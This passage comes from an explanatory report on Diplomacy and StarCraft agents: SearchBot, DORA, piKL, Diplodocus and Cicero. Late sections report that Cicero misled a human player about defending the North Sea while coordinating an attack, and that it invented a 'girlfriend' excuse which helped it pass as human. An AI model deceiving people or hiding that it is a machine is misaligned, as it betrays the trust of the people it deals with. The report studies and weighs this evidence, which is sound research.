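Cᵢ² / Σⱼ Cⱼ²,

where the sum covers all players. If three survivors draw with 16, 10 and 8 centres, they receive 61%, 24% and 15%. Under draw-size scoring, the other common system, each would get a third.

Finally, SearchBot looks for an approximate equilibrium among the candidate moves of all seven powers and plays its own part of it. It repeats the process on the next turn. A turn typically takes 2 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the settings.

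### Regret matching with numbers

SearchBot finds the equilibrium by regret matching, a method that poker programs had already used successfully. The regret for an action is how much better a player would have done so far by always choosing that action. In each round of the calculation, every power draws one action from its current policy. Each power then updates the regret for each of its candidates:

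R_new(a) = R_old(a) + v(a) − Σ_b π(b) v(b).

Here v(a) is the power's estimated score if it plays a against the actions just drawn for the other six, and π(b) is the current probability of candidate b, so the sum is the current policy's average score. In the next round, the power plays each action that has positive regret with probability proportional to that regret. If no action has positive regret, it gives all candidate actions equal probability.

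Suppose France is choosing among three candidates, each with a starting probability of one third. The orders drawn for Germany defend Burgundy well in round 1 but leave it exposed in round 2.

| | Attack Burgundy | Guard Paris | Take Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated score, round 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Regret after round 1 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Probability in round 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
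| Estimated score, round 2 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Regret after round 2 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Probability in round 3 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |

The average score in round 1 is 0.18, so attacking Burgundy has a regret of 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08. In round 2, France's policy averages 0.25 × 0.16 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.19. Attacking would have scored 0.30, so its regret rises by 0.11 to 0.03. France now attacks with 30% probability, which makes it harder for Germany to leave Burgundy exposed.

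SearchBot runs hundreds or thousands of these rounds, gives later ones more weight and draws its action from the final policy. With 20 candidate actions for each of the seven powers, there are 20⁷, or about 1.3 billion, combinations, but with sampling each round evaluates only 7 × 20 = 140 of them.

In two-player zero-sum games, the average policy over all rounds of regret matching approaches a Nash equilibrium. With seven players, regret matching guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others kept their policies. In simulated games, however, Gray and colleagues found that the average policies came close to a Nash equilibrium among the candidate actions. Policies from separate runs were also compatible, unlike those of the drivers who had learned to keep to different sides of the road. This is probably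 because every run used the same blueprint to predict how the game would continue.

### Results against people and other bots

SearchBot played 116 anonymous games on webDiplomacy, each against six people. It won 16, drew 43 and lost 57. Its average score was 26.6% (standard error 3.2 points), nearly twice the one-seventh baseline. The games' hosts chose how to score draws, and most used draw-size scoring. If every game had used sum-of-squares scoring, the average would have been 30.9%. The site's rating system, which accounts for opponents' strength, ranked SearchBot 17th among 901 no-press players.

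This is good evidence that SearchBot was stronger than the typical player on the site. However, Gray and colleagues fixed bugs and updated the model during the three months of games, so the result does not measure a single fixed version of the program. Its scores ranged from 38.0% as England to 14.6% as Turkey, but these figures are rough because it played fewer than 20 games as each power.

The next table gives average sum-of-squares scores against other programs. The best-response bot uses the same blueprint as SearchBot but picks whichever candidate would score highest if all its rivals followed the blueprint.

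| Other program | One SearchBot against six copies | One copy against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 51.1% | 0.7% |
| DipNet with self-play training | 35.2% | 0.6% |
| Blueprint without search | 52.7% | 0.9% |
| Best-response bot | 17.2% | 11.1% |

The blueprint alone scored 20.2% against six DipNets, so most of SearchBot's advantage came from the search. The best-response bot did better than SearchBot against six copies of the blueprint, scoring 69.3%. But it assumes its rivals don't search, and its score fell below one seventh against six SearchBots.

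### Trying to exploit SearchBot

Strangers in anonymous games have little chance to learn a bot's habits. Gray and colleagues therefore invited Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who had finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention, to look for weaknesses over repeated games. In each game, one of them faced six copies of the same bot. They played 35 games against each type of bot, five with each power.

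The two experts averaged 39.1% against DipNet and 22.5% against the blueprint, but only 5.7% against SearchBot, where they scored 40% as France and nothing with any other power. They faced SearchBot last with each power, after practising on the weaker bots. With only 35 games, though, the test can't rule out a weakness in SearchBot that they would have found with more time.

A trained program had more success against an imitation of SearchBot. Training an opponent against SearchBot itself would have been too slow, so the researchers trained a network to copy its play without searching. They then trained a second network to beat six copies of the first, and it scored at least 42%. A network trained the same way against the blueprint scored at least 54%. SearchBot is almost certainly harder to exploit than its imitator, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

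### Trust that lasts longer than a turn

SearchBot has no separate method for sending signals. Friendly orders become candidates because human players make them, and the search favours them only if they improve the predicted result. For example, in one search of the opening turn, Italy's candidates included supporting the Austrian fleet in Trieste.

Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion, reviewed seven of the webDiplomacy games and rated SearchBot's play from 2 to 10 out of 10. In one game, SearchBot played Russia, and Goff thought it and Turkey had successfully signalled an alliance. But SearchBot later built a fleet in Sevastopol, on the Black Sea. Goff thought an army would have been more useful there and would not have warned Turkey of an attack.

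The network's input is only the current board and the most recent orders. Suppose Turkey has kept peace with Russia for five years in one game, but betrayed Russia two years ago in another. If the board and the latest orders are now the same, SearchBot makes the same forecast in both games. It therefore can't reward past loyalty or punish an old betrayal. It may also underestimate how long a player it attacks will remain hostile.

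This is a serious handicap near the end of a game, when rivals may have to stop fighting and unite against a leader. Gray and colleagues observed that SearchBot sometimes kept attacking the players it needed as allies. Goff gave his lowest rating to a game in which SearchBot, as France, kept fighting Germany instead of helping Italy stop another player from winning. The lack of memory may not be the only cause. Players have more units late in the game, so the candidates cover a smaller share of the possible actions, and in some positions none of them could have prevented the loss.

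Searching further ahead would take a lot of computation even with so few candidates. With 20 per power, one turn has 1.3 billion combinations, which can lead to a huge number of different positions, and planning a second turn would require a policy for each position considered. Two turns also cover only one year of the game, while alliances in Diplomacy can last for several.

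## Learning Diplomacy with and without human data

DipNet, SearchBot and the agents of Anthony and colleagues all began with networks that imitated people. Go programs turned out not to need this. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned through self-play alone. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which DeepMind's David Silver recalled that, in 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero found the corner openings people had refined over thousands of years, then replaced some with its own. Top players have since adopted the new openings.

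Go is a two-player zero-sum game, where self-play is safe. Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) tested how far it gets with seven players.

### DORA: learning values and orders from scratch

The agent DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) starts with only the rules of Diplomacy. It trains two neural networks together. A value network predicts each player's final score from a position, and a proposal network suggests sets of orders to consider.

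On each turn of a training game, DORA draws 250 actions per player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most probable. Like SearchBot, it uses regret matching to find an approximate equilibrium among these candidates. The proposal network then learns to suggest actions as often as the equilibrium uses them. The value network learns from the average score that the equilibrium leads to. Before the end of the game, and leaving aside any discount on later rewards, the update is

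V_new(s) = (1 − α) V(s) + α Σ_a σ(a) V(f(s, a)).

Here s is the position, a is a combination of one action per player, σ(a) is its probability in the equilibrium, f(s, a) is the position it leads to, and α sets the size of the step. For example, if the equilibrium leads with equal probability to two positions worth 0.3 and 0.5 to France, the current position's value for France moves towards 0.4. At the end of a game, the update uses the real score instead of a prediction, and over many games the values of earlier positions come to reflect these scores.

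However, the proposal network can't learn to suggest an action that never becomes a candidate. In one game, a French army stood in Tyrolia, next to Austria's home centres. Austria had more than 4 million valid actions, and only two of them would dislodge the army and leave it a single possible retreat. Neither was among DORA's candidates, so it rated the position highly for France. Its human opponents quickly spotted the threat.

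DORA looks for such actions with a method called double oracle. It computes an equilibrium among the current candidates, searches a larger pool for an action that would score better against that equilibrium, adds it to the candidates and recomputes the equilibrium. Filling the pool with random orders hardly helps, because 1,000 random tries would have had less than a 1% chance of finding Austria's move. DORA instead takes a promising action and changes only the orders of units around one place on the map. In the two-player tests below, double oracle with these local changes raised the agent's rating by 96 Elo points, compared with 29 for random orders. A 96-point gain means an expected score of about 63% against the version without double oracle. The fully trained agent proposes Austria's move straight away.

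### Two players and seven players

Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) first trained DORA on France vs. Austria, a popular two-player variant with the full map and the usual target of 18 centres. The variant still has a huge number of possible actions but no alliances. Five leading players of the variant, including the one ranked first on webDiplomacy, played 26 games against DORA after as much practice as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck in its own random choices.

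DORA was therefore stronger than the best human players at this variant, but its strategy was still some way from an equilibrium. An opponent trained to exploit it won 90.5% of the time.

Each seven-player game takes much more computation, so the researchers used a smaller network and left out the search for new orders in the first stage of training. They also trained a second DORA from a different random start, and a human-started agent. The human-started agent used the same kind of self-play, but it began with networks that imitated people and drew its candidate orders from the imitation network throughout training. The table gives average sum-of-squares scores, where 14.3% means equal strength.

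| Other program | One DORA against six copies | One copy against six DORAs |
|---|---|---|
| DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| Human-started agent | 2.2% | 3.2% |
| Second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |

A lone SearchBot scores close to nothing among six DORAs, and a lone DORA does not score above 14.3%, an equal share for seven players, among six SearchBots. A difference in strength alone would not explain both results, since the stronger agent should do well against six copies of the weaker one. This suggests that the two have settled into different equilibria. For example, they may differ on which of two allied units attacks and which supports it, so a lone agent may order support for a move that no other player makes.

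### Separate equilibria or unfinished training

Some evidence suggests that DORA may also have done badly among human-like agents because its training was incomplete. An agent trained from scratch without the search for new orders scored 3.5% against six SearchBots. Another 60,000 training updates with the search, a fifth as many as it had already had, raised its score to 8.0%. Three Diplomacy experts who later reviewed a retrained DORA for Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) also found mistakes that have little to do with conventions. One described "easily avoidable blunders even when working alone".

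Incomplete training can't easily explain the games between the two DORAs. They learned by the same method, so if only strength mattered, each should score about 14.3% against six copies of the other, but they scored 7.5% and 3.2%. More training also made the agent that started from human data worse against human-like opponents. Its score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 updates to 28.4% after 300,000. The retrained DORA, with its larger network, still scored only 13% in a varied population of mostly human-like agents.

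Both explanations are probably partly right. Separate runs do learn incompatible ways of playing, although the evidence for this is a single pair of DORA runs. It is much less certain that those ways of playing are equilibria, since DORA was easy to exploit even in the two-player game. Better training would probably remove the blunders, but self-play would still not steer the agent towards the conventions people use.

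Starting from human play helps, but the effect fades as training continues. The agent that started this way beat SearchBot soundly, but in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that it predicted only 37.8% of the individual orders in human games, compared with 29.1% for DORA. In Hanabi, Dizdarević and colleagues found that agents that started by imitating humans but trained without a penalty for straying from human play cooperated much worse with human-like bots.

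### The piKL rule

Jacob and colleagues built such a penalty into the search itself, in a method called piKL. Let τ(a) be the probability that a network trained on human games gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's estimated value. piKL looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ_a π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)].

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π matches the human policy and grows as π moves away from it. λ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

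The probabilities must add up to 1. With a multiplier μ for that condition, setting the derivative for each π(a) to zero gives

Q(a) − λ log[π(a)/τ(a)] − λ − μ = 0,

and therefore

log π(a) = log τ(a) + Q(a)/λ − (1 + μ/λ).

The term in brackets is the same for every action, so it only scales the probabilities to add up to 1. What remains is the piKL rule:

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose the first of two actions 90% of the time and the second 10%, but the first is worth 0.2 and the second 0.4. The rule starts from the human odds of 9 to 1 in favor of the first action and multiplies the 1 by exp(0.2/λ).

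| λ | Second action's odds multiplied by | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 55% | 45% |
| 0.01 | about 485 million | about 1 in 54 million | almost 100% |

At λ = 1, the policy is very close to how humans usually play, and at λ = 0.01, human play has almost no influence on it. The two actions are equally likely when λ is about 0.09.

In Diplomacy, an action's value depends on what the other six players do, and their policies depend on one another in turn. The search therefore recalculates every player's policy over many rounds:

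π_t(a) ∝ exp[(Q_{t−1}(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ_{t−1} + λ)].

Q_{t−1} is the action's average value against the moves drawn for the other players so far. The temperature κ makes early choices more random. As κ shrinks towards zero, the formula approaches the simple rule above.

With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as well as the imitation network it started from, and scored 1.4 times as much as that network when playing against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, which penalises departures from human play only mildly, piKL was slightly stronger than the same search without a penalty and predicted human orders better. The human-regularised search that Hu and colleagues used in Hanabi is a form of piKL, and Cicero, an agent for Diplomacy with messages, uses another.

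### DiL-piKL and Diplodocus

Strong players abandon common habits for a good move more readily than weak players do, but a single λ for all players can't represent this difference. Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) therefore developed DiL-piKL, short for distributional lambda piKL, which draws a new λ for each player in every round. In the example above, a rival who is equally likely to have a λ of 0.1 or 0.01 would choose the first action about 27% of the time. The agent then has to prepare for both kinds of opponent.

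The agent can use a different λ for itself. During play, it models all players with values from 0.0001 to 0.1 but usually chooses its own orders with 0.0001, so it predicts humanlike play from others without having to play that way itself. On the first turn it uses 0.01, which makes its openings more varied and more like those of human players.

Diplodocus, the agent trained with this method, learns much as DORA does but uses DiL-piKL instead of regret matching. Its model of human play was trained on about 46,000 webDiplomacy games, with and without messages, and imitates only the top half of rated players. The agent's networks are initialized from this model, which also serves as a fixed anchor throughout training. Double oracle was unnecessary because the anchor supplied a wide enough range of actions.

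Diplodocus-High was trained with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-Low with 0.0001 and 0.1. As training went on, Diplodocus-High got much stronger while still predicting human moves well, whereas DORA and an agent that only started from human play drifted away from human moves. Using DiL-piKL only during play, with networks trained only to imitate people, did not improve results over an ordinary search. Results improved when it was also used in training, where the value network learned what positions are worth when competent, human-like players continue the game.

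### The tournament with human players

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) then entered four agents in a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, and each agent played 50 games. The agents were the two versions of Diplodocus, the retrained DORA, and BRBot, which had learned a best response to the imitation network.

The participants knew that every game included an AI, but all names were hidden. They were paid by the hour, so they had no financial reason to collude. Turns lasted five minutes. Games started in 1901 on the game's calendar and could end at random from 1909 onward, which kept players from planning for a known last turn. The ranking covers the 43 participants, including agents, who played at least five games, and uses Elo ratings that adjust for the strength of the opposition and the powers each player was assigned.

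| Rank | Player | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

The ± figures are standard errors, and they are too large to establish the order of the top players. Diplodocus-High leads the second-placed human by 2 points, with a standard error of about 7 on the difference, and BRBot by 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6. Two people had higher averages than either Diplodocus agent, 35% and 29%, but they played only three games between them. A contractor also ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules intended. The tournament is good evidence that Diplodocus plays at expert level, but not that it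 beats the best human players.

The gap to DORA is much clearer, at 14 points with a standard error of 5. Computer-only games separate the training methods further. For these games, Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) added each agent to a fixed population of eight others and drew each game's seven players at random.

| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score in the population |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% |
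| Self-play from imitation networks | Starting point only | 15% |
| The same, with proposals from the imitation network | Starting point and candidate orders | 20% |
| BRBot | Rivals that imitate people | 18% |
| Diplodocus-High | Starting point and a lasting penalty | 28% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Starting point and a lasting penalty | 29% |

The standard errors are only about 1 point, but five of the eight agents in the population used DiL-piKL themselves, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

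The three experts reviewed seven games by each tournament agent without knowing which agent was which. All of them chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional" and another called it "very weak". Their comments also suggest that Diplodocus shared a weakness with SearchBot. One expert thought Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn and so lost trust it had just built. Another saw Diplodocus-High keep offering an alliance to a player who had already turned it down.

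### Enough human games, and habits worth keeping

Human regularisation needs a reasonable model of how people play. Diplomacy has the large collection of human games that Paquette and colleagues used for DipNet, but a new game or a new kind of negotiation would have no such data.

The method may need less data than DipNet had. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) measured how much human data a similar penalty needs in simulated driving. Their self-play drivers caused collisions in 2.1% of tests among recorded human traffic. With an anchor trained on 30 minutes of human driving, the rate fell to 0.7%, and 30 hours of data brought no further improvement. However, the recorded cars could not react, and avoiding a crash is simpler than judging whether another player will keep a promise. Nobody has yet run the same experiment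 in Diplomacy.

A method that needs little training data can still depend indirectly on a larger set of human games. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, trained a language model on the results of piKL searches and estimated that it needed 1.5% as much data as Cicero. It averaged 23.0% in a pool of agents playing without search, ahead of Cicero's 20.8%. However, the piKL searches used DipNet as the anchor, so the method also relied on the human games used to train DipNet.

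The method also depends on human habits being worth staying near. Under the piKL rule, an action that the human model gives zero probability stays at zero however valuable it is, and a rare action needs a large advantage in value to become likely unless λ is small. In Go, a strong pull toward human play could have kept AlphaGo Zero from replacing the old corner openings. In seven-player Diplomacy, human habits are valuable mainly because the other players share them, and they offer little protection among players who don't. An agent whose training started from human play scored 3.2% against six DORA agents.

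## Diplomacy with messages: the Cicero agent

In full-press Diplomacy, England no longer has to guess whether France will attack Burgundy, because France can ask England for support and offer something in return. They talk in private, so Germany doesn't learn of the plan, and France can meanwhile promise Germany peace.

### Promises that bind no one

The rules don't enforce these agreements, so England can promise to support France and then attack it instead. The main reason to keep a promise is that the players may need each other again next turn.

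In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) studied agents that negotiate through a fixed protocol instead of free text. Under one protocol, two agents can agree on the exact orders they will both give next turn. When agreements were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't. When agreements were not binding, agents that followed simple rules for breaking them won almost three times as often as agents that always kept them.

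The researchers then made the other agents retaliate against anyone who broke an agreement. When most players did this, simple cheating agents won less often than agents that always kept their word. A cheating agent that adapted to such opponents still had a slight advantage, but it did best by breaking agreements very rarely. A reputation for honesty is therefore valuable when other players remember a betrayal and respond to it.

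### From the board to a message

Cicero, which Meta (2022) announced in November 2022, negotiates in ordinary English. It combines a language model with a planning method similar to the one in Diplodocus. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the process with a message that Cicero writes as England. Cicero has proposed that both countries move into the English Channel, so that neither gets in. France declines because it needs to move to the Mid-Atlantic to guard against Italy.

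Cicero first estimates what each player will do. A network trained on human games uses the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations to assign a probability to each set of orders a player might write. Cicero keeps 35 of these sets per player. France's reply should raise the probability of a move from Brest to the Mid-Atlantic.

On its own, this network is easy to manipulate. In one position, it predicted with 94% probability that England would convoy an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to convoy the army to Belgium, although England had not agreed to this. The network then predicted Belgium with 85% probability. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement.

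The planning step corrects for this with a form of piKL, which also considers what each player stands to gain. Because conversations are private, Cicero runs a separate calculation for each rival, based on the messages the two of them have exchanged. It then combines the predictions and chooses the orders a that maximise

u(a) + λ log τ(a).

Here u(a) is Cicero's expected score, τ(a) is the probability that the network assigns to those orders after the conversation so far, and λ is 0.003. The second term only weakly favours orders that fit the conversation. For example, if one set of orders is 100 times less likely than another given the conversation, Cicero still prefers it if it raises the expected score by more than 1.4 percentage points.

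A message's intent is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient. The orders Cicero has chosen for itself become the sender's half. In the example, it plans to move from London to the North Sea. For the half belonging to France, the recipient, Cicero considers orders that France is likely to give and that a person might plausibly discuss at this point. It then picks the ones that are best for itself, including the move to the Mid-Atlantic.

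A language model with 2.7 billion parameters then receives the board, the conversation and the intent, and writes, "Okay, I'll move to North Sea then."

Before Cicero sends a message, several filters check it. Sixteen classifiers look for nonsense, such as a wrong place name or a reply that doesn't follow from the conversation. They rejected 53% of drafts in games with people. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A third predicts how the recipient would react to each of eight drafts and, if the differences are large enough, discards the three that are worst for Cicero. This third filter is mainly meant to stop Cicero from telling a rival where it is about to attack.

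Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it submits its latest orders. In another of the paper's examples, Cicero plays France and offers to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an English retreat with 85% probability and withdraws its own fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and sends its fleet against Edinburgh. If England demands that the French armies also leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies where they are.

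Cicero only predicts what the sender of a message will do and never directly estimates whether the message is deceptive. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used one of Cicero's models to detect proposals likely to be deceptive.

### Learning to connect words with orders

To learn to write from an intent, the language model needed examples of messages paired with plans. Human players don't record their plans, and their final orders are an unreliable guide because they may have lied or changed their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained another network to predict the orders a conversation implied.

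The researchers first removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, based on an estimate of how likely the player was to receive a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" afterwards. When labelling a message, they added invented replies in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders, so that the network would treat the plan as agreed. In a test on 194 messages, the network's predictions included the orders mentioned in the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version.

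Intents improved the messages. Two Diplomacy experts from the team judged drafts for 126 positions without knowing which model had written them. They found 93% of Cicero's drafts consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model that saw the board but had no intents. They rated 37% of Cicero's drafts as high quality, compared with 29% of the other model's.

This method relies heavily on Diplomacy's formal orders. A plan is a short list of legal moves, so software can attach it to a message, simulate its results and check whether the player carried it out. Plans in most real negotiations are harder to write down.

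Cicero also relies on an archive of 125,261 games from webDiplomacy, 40,408 of which include messages, about 12.9 million messages in total. The language model, the model that predicts human play and the classifiers that detect nonsense were all trained on examples from this archive. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) showed in *Democratizing Diplomacy* that general language models can now play full-press games without such training.

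### Forty games in an online league

Bakhtin and colleagues entered Cicero in 40 games of a webDiplomacy league between 19 August and 13 October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and games ended after the in-game year 1908. Cicero faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages, or about 130 per game.

Cicero's average sum-of-squares score was 25.8%. An equal share among the seven players would be 14.3%, which is a more useful comparison than the opponents' average of 12.4%, because that average is just the remaining 74.2% divided by six. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it came second to a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

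The players didn't know they were facing a program. The website tells users that it takes part in AI research, but the researchers did not announce Cicero's presence in these games. They wanted to see whether it could pass as human and expected people to treat a known bot differently. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the agent so they could attack it. The researchers told the players afterwards and asked for permission to publish their conversations.

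No message during the games showed that a player had recognised Cicero as a bot, though one player mentioned suspecting a bot in a chat after a game. The researchers acknowledge that the short turns may have helped to hide Cicero's mistakes. In a test game against one of the researchers, Cicero suggested that Italy move an army to Venice and later objected to the move.

### How much the talk mattered

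The league results show how strong the whole agent was, but not how much of its success came from negotiation. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that human players tended to gain more centres in years when they discussed moves or built rapport, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.20. Winners also used more negotiation tactics than losers with the same number of centres. But better players may simply write more, so these findings don't show that talking caused the gains.

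Bakhtin and colleagues compared Cicero's final orders in the league with the orders it would have given at the start of each turn, before exchanging any messages. They also calculated what Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, would have played. The table gives averages per game.

| Orders | Supports between players that changed the result | Supported moves that the other player actually made |
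|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Cicero, before talking | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Cicero, after talking | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Human players | 1.7 | 3.5 |

Exchanging messages helped Cicero coordinate, but people still coordinated better with one another. In simulated games, a version of Cicero that neither wrote nor read messages scored 10.5% against six normal copies, which is less than an equal share.

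In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) found a smaller effect. They ran 180 games between copies of Cicero, with three copies in each game able to send messages. Depending on the game, these copies sent normal messages, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. Copies in the best setting gained 0.2 more centres than those sending random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Copies playing as France gained 2.8 more than those playing as Russia. This is consistent with the simulated games above, because a player cut off from all conversation may do badly even if the wording of messages makes little difference.

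Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, which filled the other seats. Players came from Diplomacy forums, earned at least $70 per game and knew that bots were taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong. The average number of centres shows its advantage more clearly. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 centres and people with 1.0, but as Italy the averages were 4.1 and 3.9.

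To measure persuasion, the researchers asked people to enter their planned orders before the talks began, and recorded Cicero's plans automatically. An attempt counted as successful if the recipient's final orders included a suggested move that was not in the original plan. A commitment counted as broken if a player agreed to a move and then didn't make it.

| Sender and recipient | Successful persuasion attempts | Messages with a broken commitment |
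|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Person to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to person | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at persuading other people. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), co-author Jonathan May attributes Cicero's strength to its knowledge of good moves and says it struggles to be convincing. Distrust of bots may explain part of the gap, because players became fairly good at telling which opponents were Cicero. Players also lied deliberately in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 of 5,151), compared with 2% of their messages to each other (45 of 2,276).

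Cicero therefore seems to succeed mainly because of the moves it chooses, with some help from communication. One reason, which its designers acknowledge, is that Cicero considers how messages affect orders on the current turn, but not how they might build or damage a relationship over the rest of the game.

### A change of mind or a planned betrayal

Bakhtin and colleagues call Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Answering questions on Reddit as MetaAI_Official, the team wrote that Cicero may change its planned moves but does not intentionally lie to opponents. They added that the best players rarely lie because it destroys trust.

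The design supports much of this account. When Cicero writes about the current turn, its language model receives the orders that Cicero intends to play at that moment. But the model sometimes writes messages that contradict Cicero's intent, and in one test the filter for this problem caught only 65% of them. Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* therefore overstates the case when it reports that the designers had removed the ability to lie. Cicero can also keep an attack secret without saying anything false.

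*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that the game logs show planned deception. In its main example, Cicero plays France and agrees with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promises to defend England if anyone invades there. Once England believes this, Cicero tells Germany that they are ready to attack. The paper argues that a change of mind can't explain the promise, because Cicero had already planned the attack when it promised to defend England.

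The sequence is strong evidence that Cicero misled England in a way that helped the attack, but weaker evidence that Cicero planned the deception. Cicero makes a new plan for each message, and no part of the system searches for a false promise that would leave England exposed. An intent contains only orders for Cicero and the recipient, so it can't directly express a promise to help if someone else attacks. The language model may have produced the promise by imitating human negotiators. The orders Cicero intended when it wrote to England would be better evidence than the conversation alone.

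Promises about later turns are also less reliable than statements about the current one. For future turns, the intent comes from a network that imitates people, not from Cicero's planning. When the next turn arrives, Cicero may find a better move, and it only weakly favors orders that fit the conversation. In another game, Cicero as Austria attacked Russia after the two had agreed not to fight, and explained that it had expected Russia to attack first.

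Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not it intends to. Cicero could fit this definition without planning to lie. It discards draft messages that are likely to hurt its position, and it may keep a false reassurance because the reassurance is useful. Their selected examples show that Cicero misled people, but not how often.

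Wongkamjan and colleagues used software to count broken commitments. Their counts suggest that Cicero was no less reliable than people, but only about half of the cases the software flagged were real, and it can't detect a broken alliance. Players thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. These judgements are poor evidence, because players identified only five of the 45 lies that people told one another.

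Cicero told a different kind of falsehood after its servers failed for ten minutes. When asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The designers knew that the language model tended to invent personal details, which are common in human chats, and had blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce the problem. Cicero was probably imitating those chats rather than lying strategically, but the excuse still helped it pass as human.

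When AFP asked about these findings, Meta did not contest the claim of deception. According to the report on SpaceDaily, the company called Cicero "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to use the research in its products.

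## StarCraft II: AlphaStar and its league of opponents

Two-player StarCraft II is zero-sum, like two-player poker, so the players have nothing to negotiate. But the game is far too large for anyone to compute an equilibrium exactly. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) approached the problem with AlphaStar, which they trained partly against agents whose only purpose was to find its weaknesses.

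### Economy, scouting and control

Each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather resources, which the player uses to produce more workers, buildings and soldiers and to develop better technology. A player who loses every building loses the game.

Spending on workers brings in more resources later but leaves fewer soldiers to defend the base now. An early attack can punish an opponent who has spent too much on growth, but if it fails, the attacker falls behind. What a player should build therefore depends on what the opponent is building, but players see only the areas near their own units and buildings. The "fog of war" hides the rest, though players can scout it by sending a unit to look. Huang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023) that poker players have no such way to uncover hidden cards.

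The game also runs in real time, and professionals issue hundreds of commands a minute. Players have to run the economy ("macro") while controlling individual units in battle ("micro"). Good micro can let a smaller army win a battle, for example by concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemies.

Each player picks one of three races: Terran, Protoss or Zerg. The races have different units and buildings and need different strategies, so most professionals specialise in one. In *AlphaStar Unplugged*, Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues (2023) put the average game at about 11 minutes, or 15,000 steps of the game's internal clock, with roughly 10²⁶ possible actions at each step.

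### Why beating the latest copy is not enough

Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by training only against the latest version of itself. If it starts by playing rock, it learns to beat rock with paper, then paper with scissors, and then scissors with rock, which is where it started.

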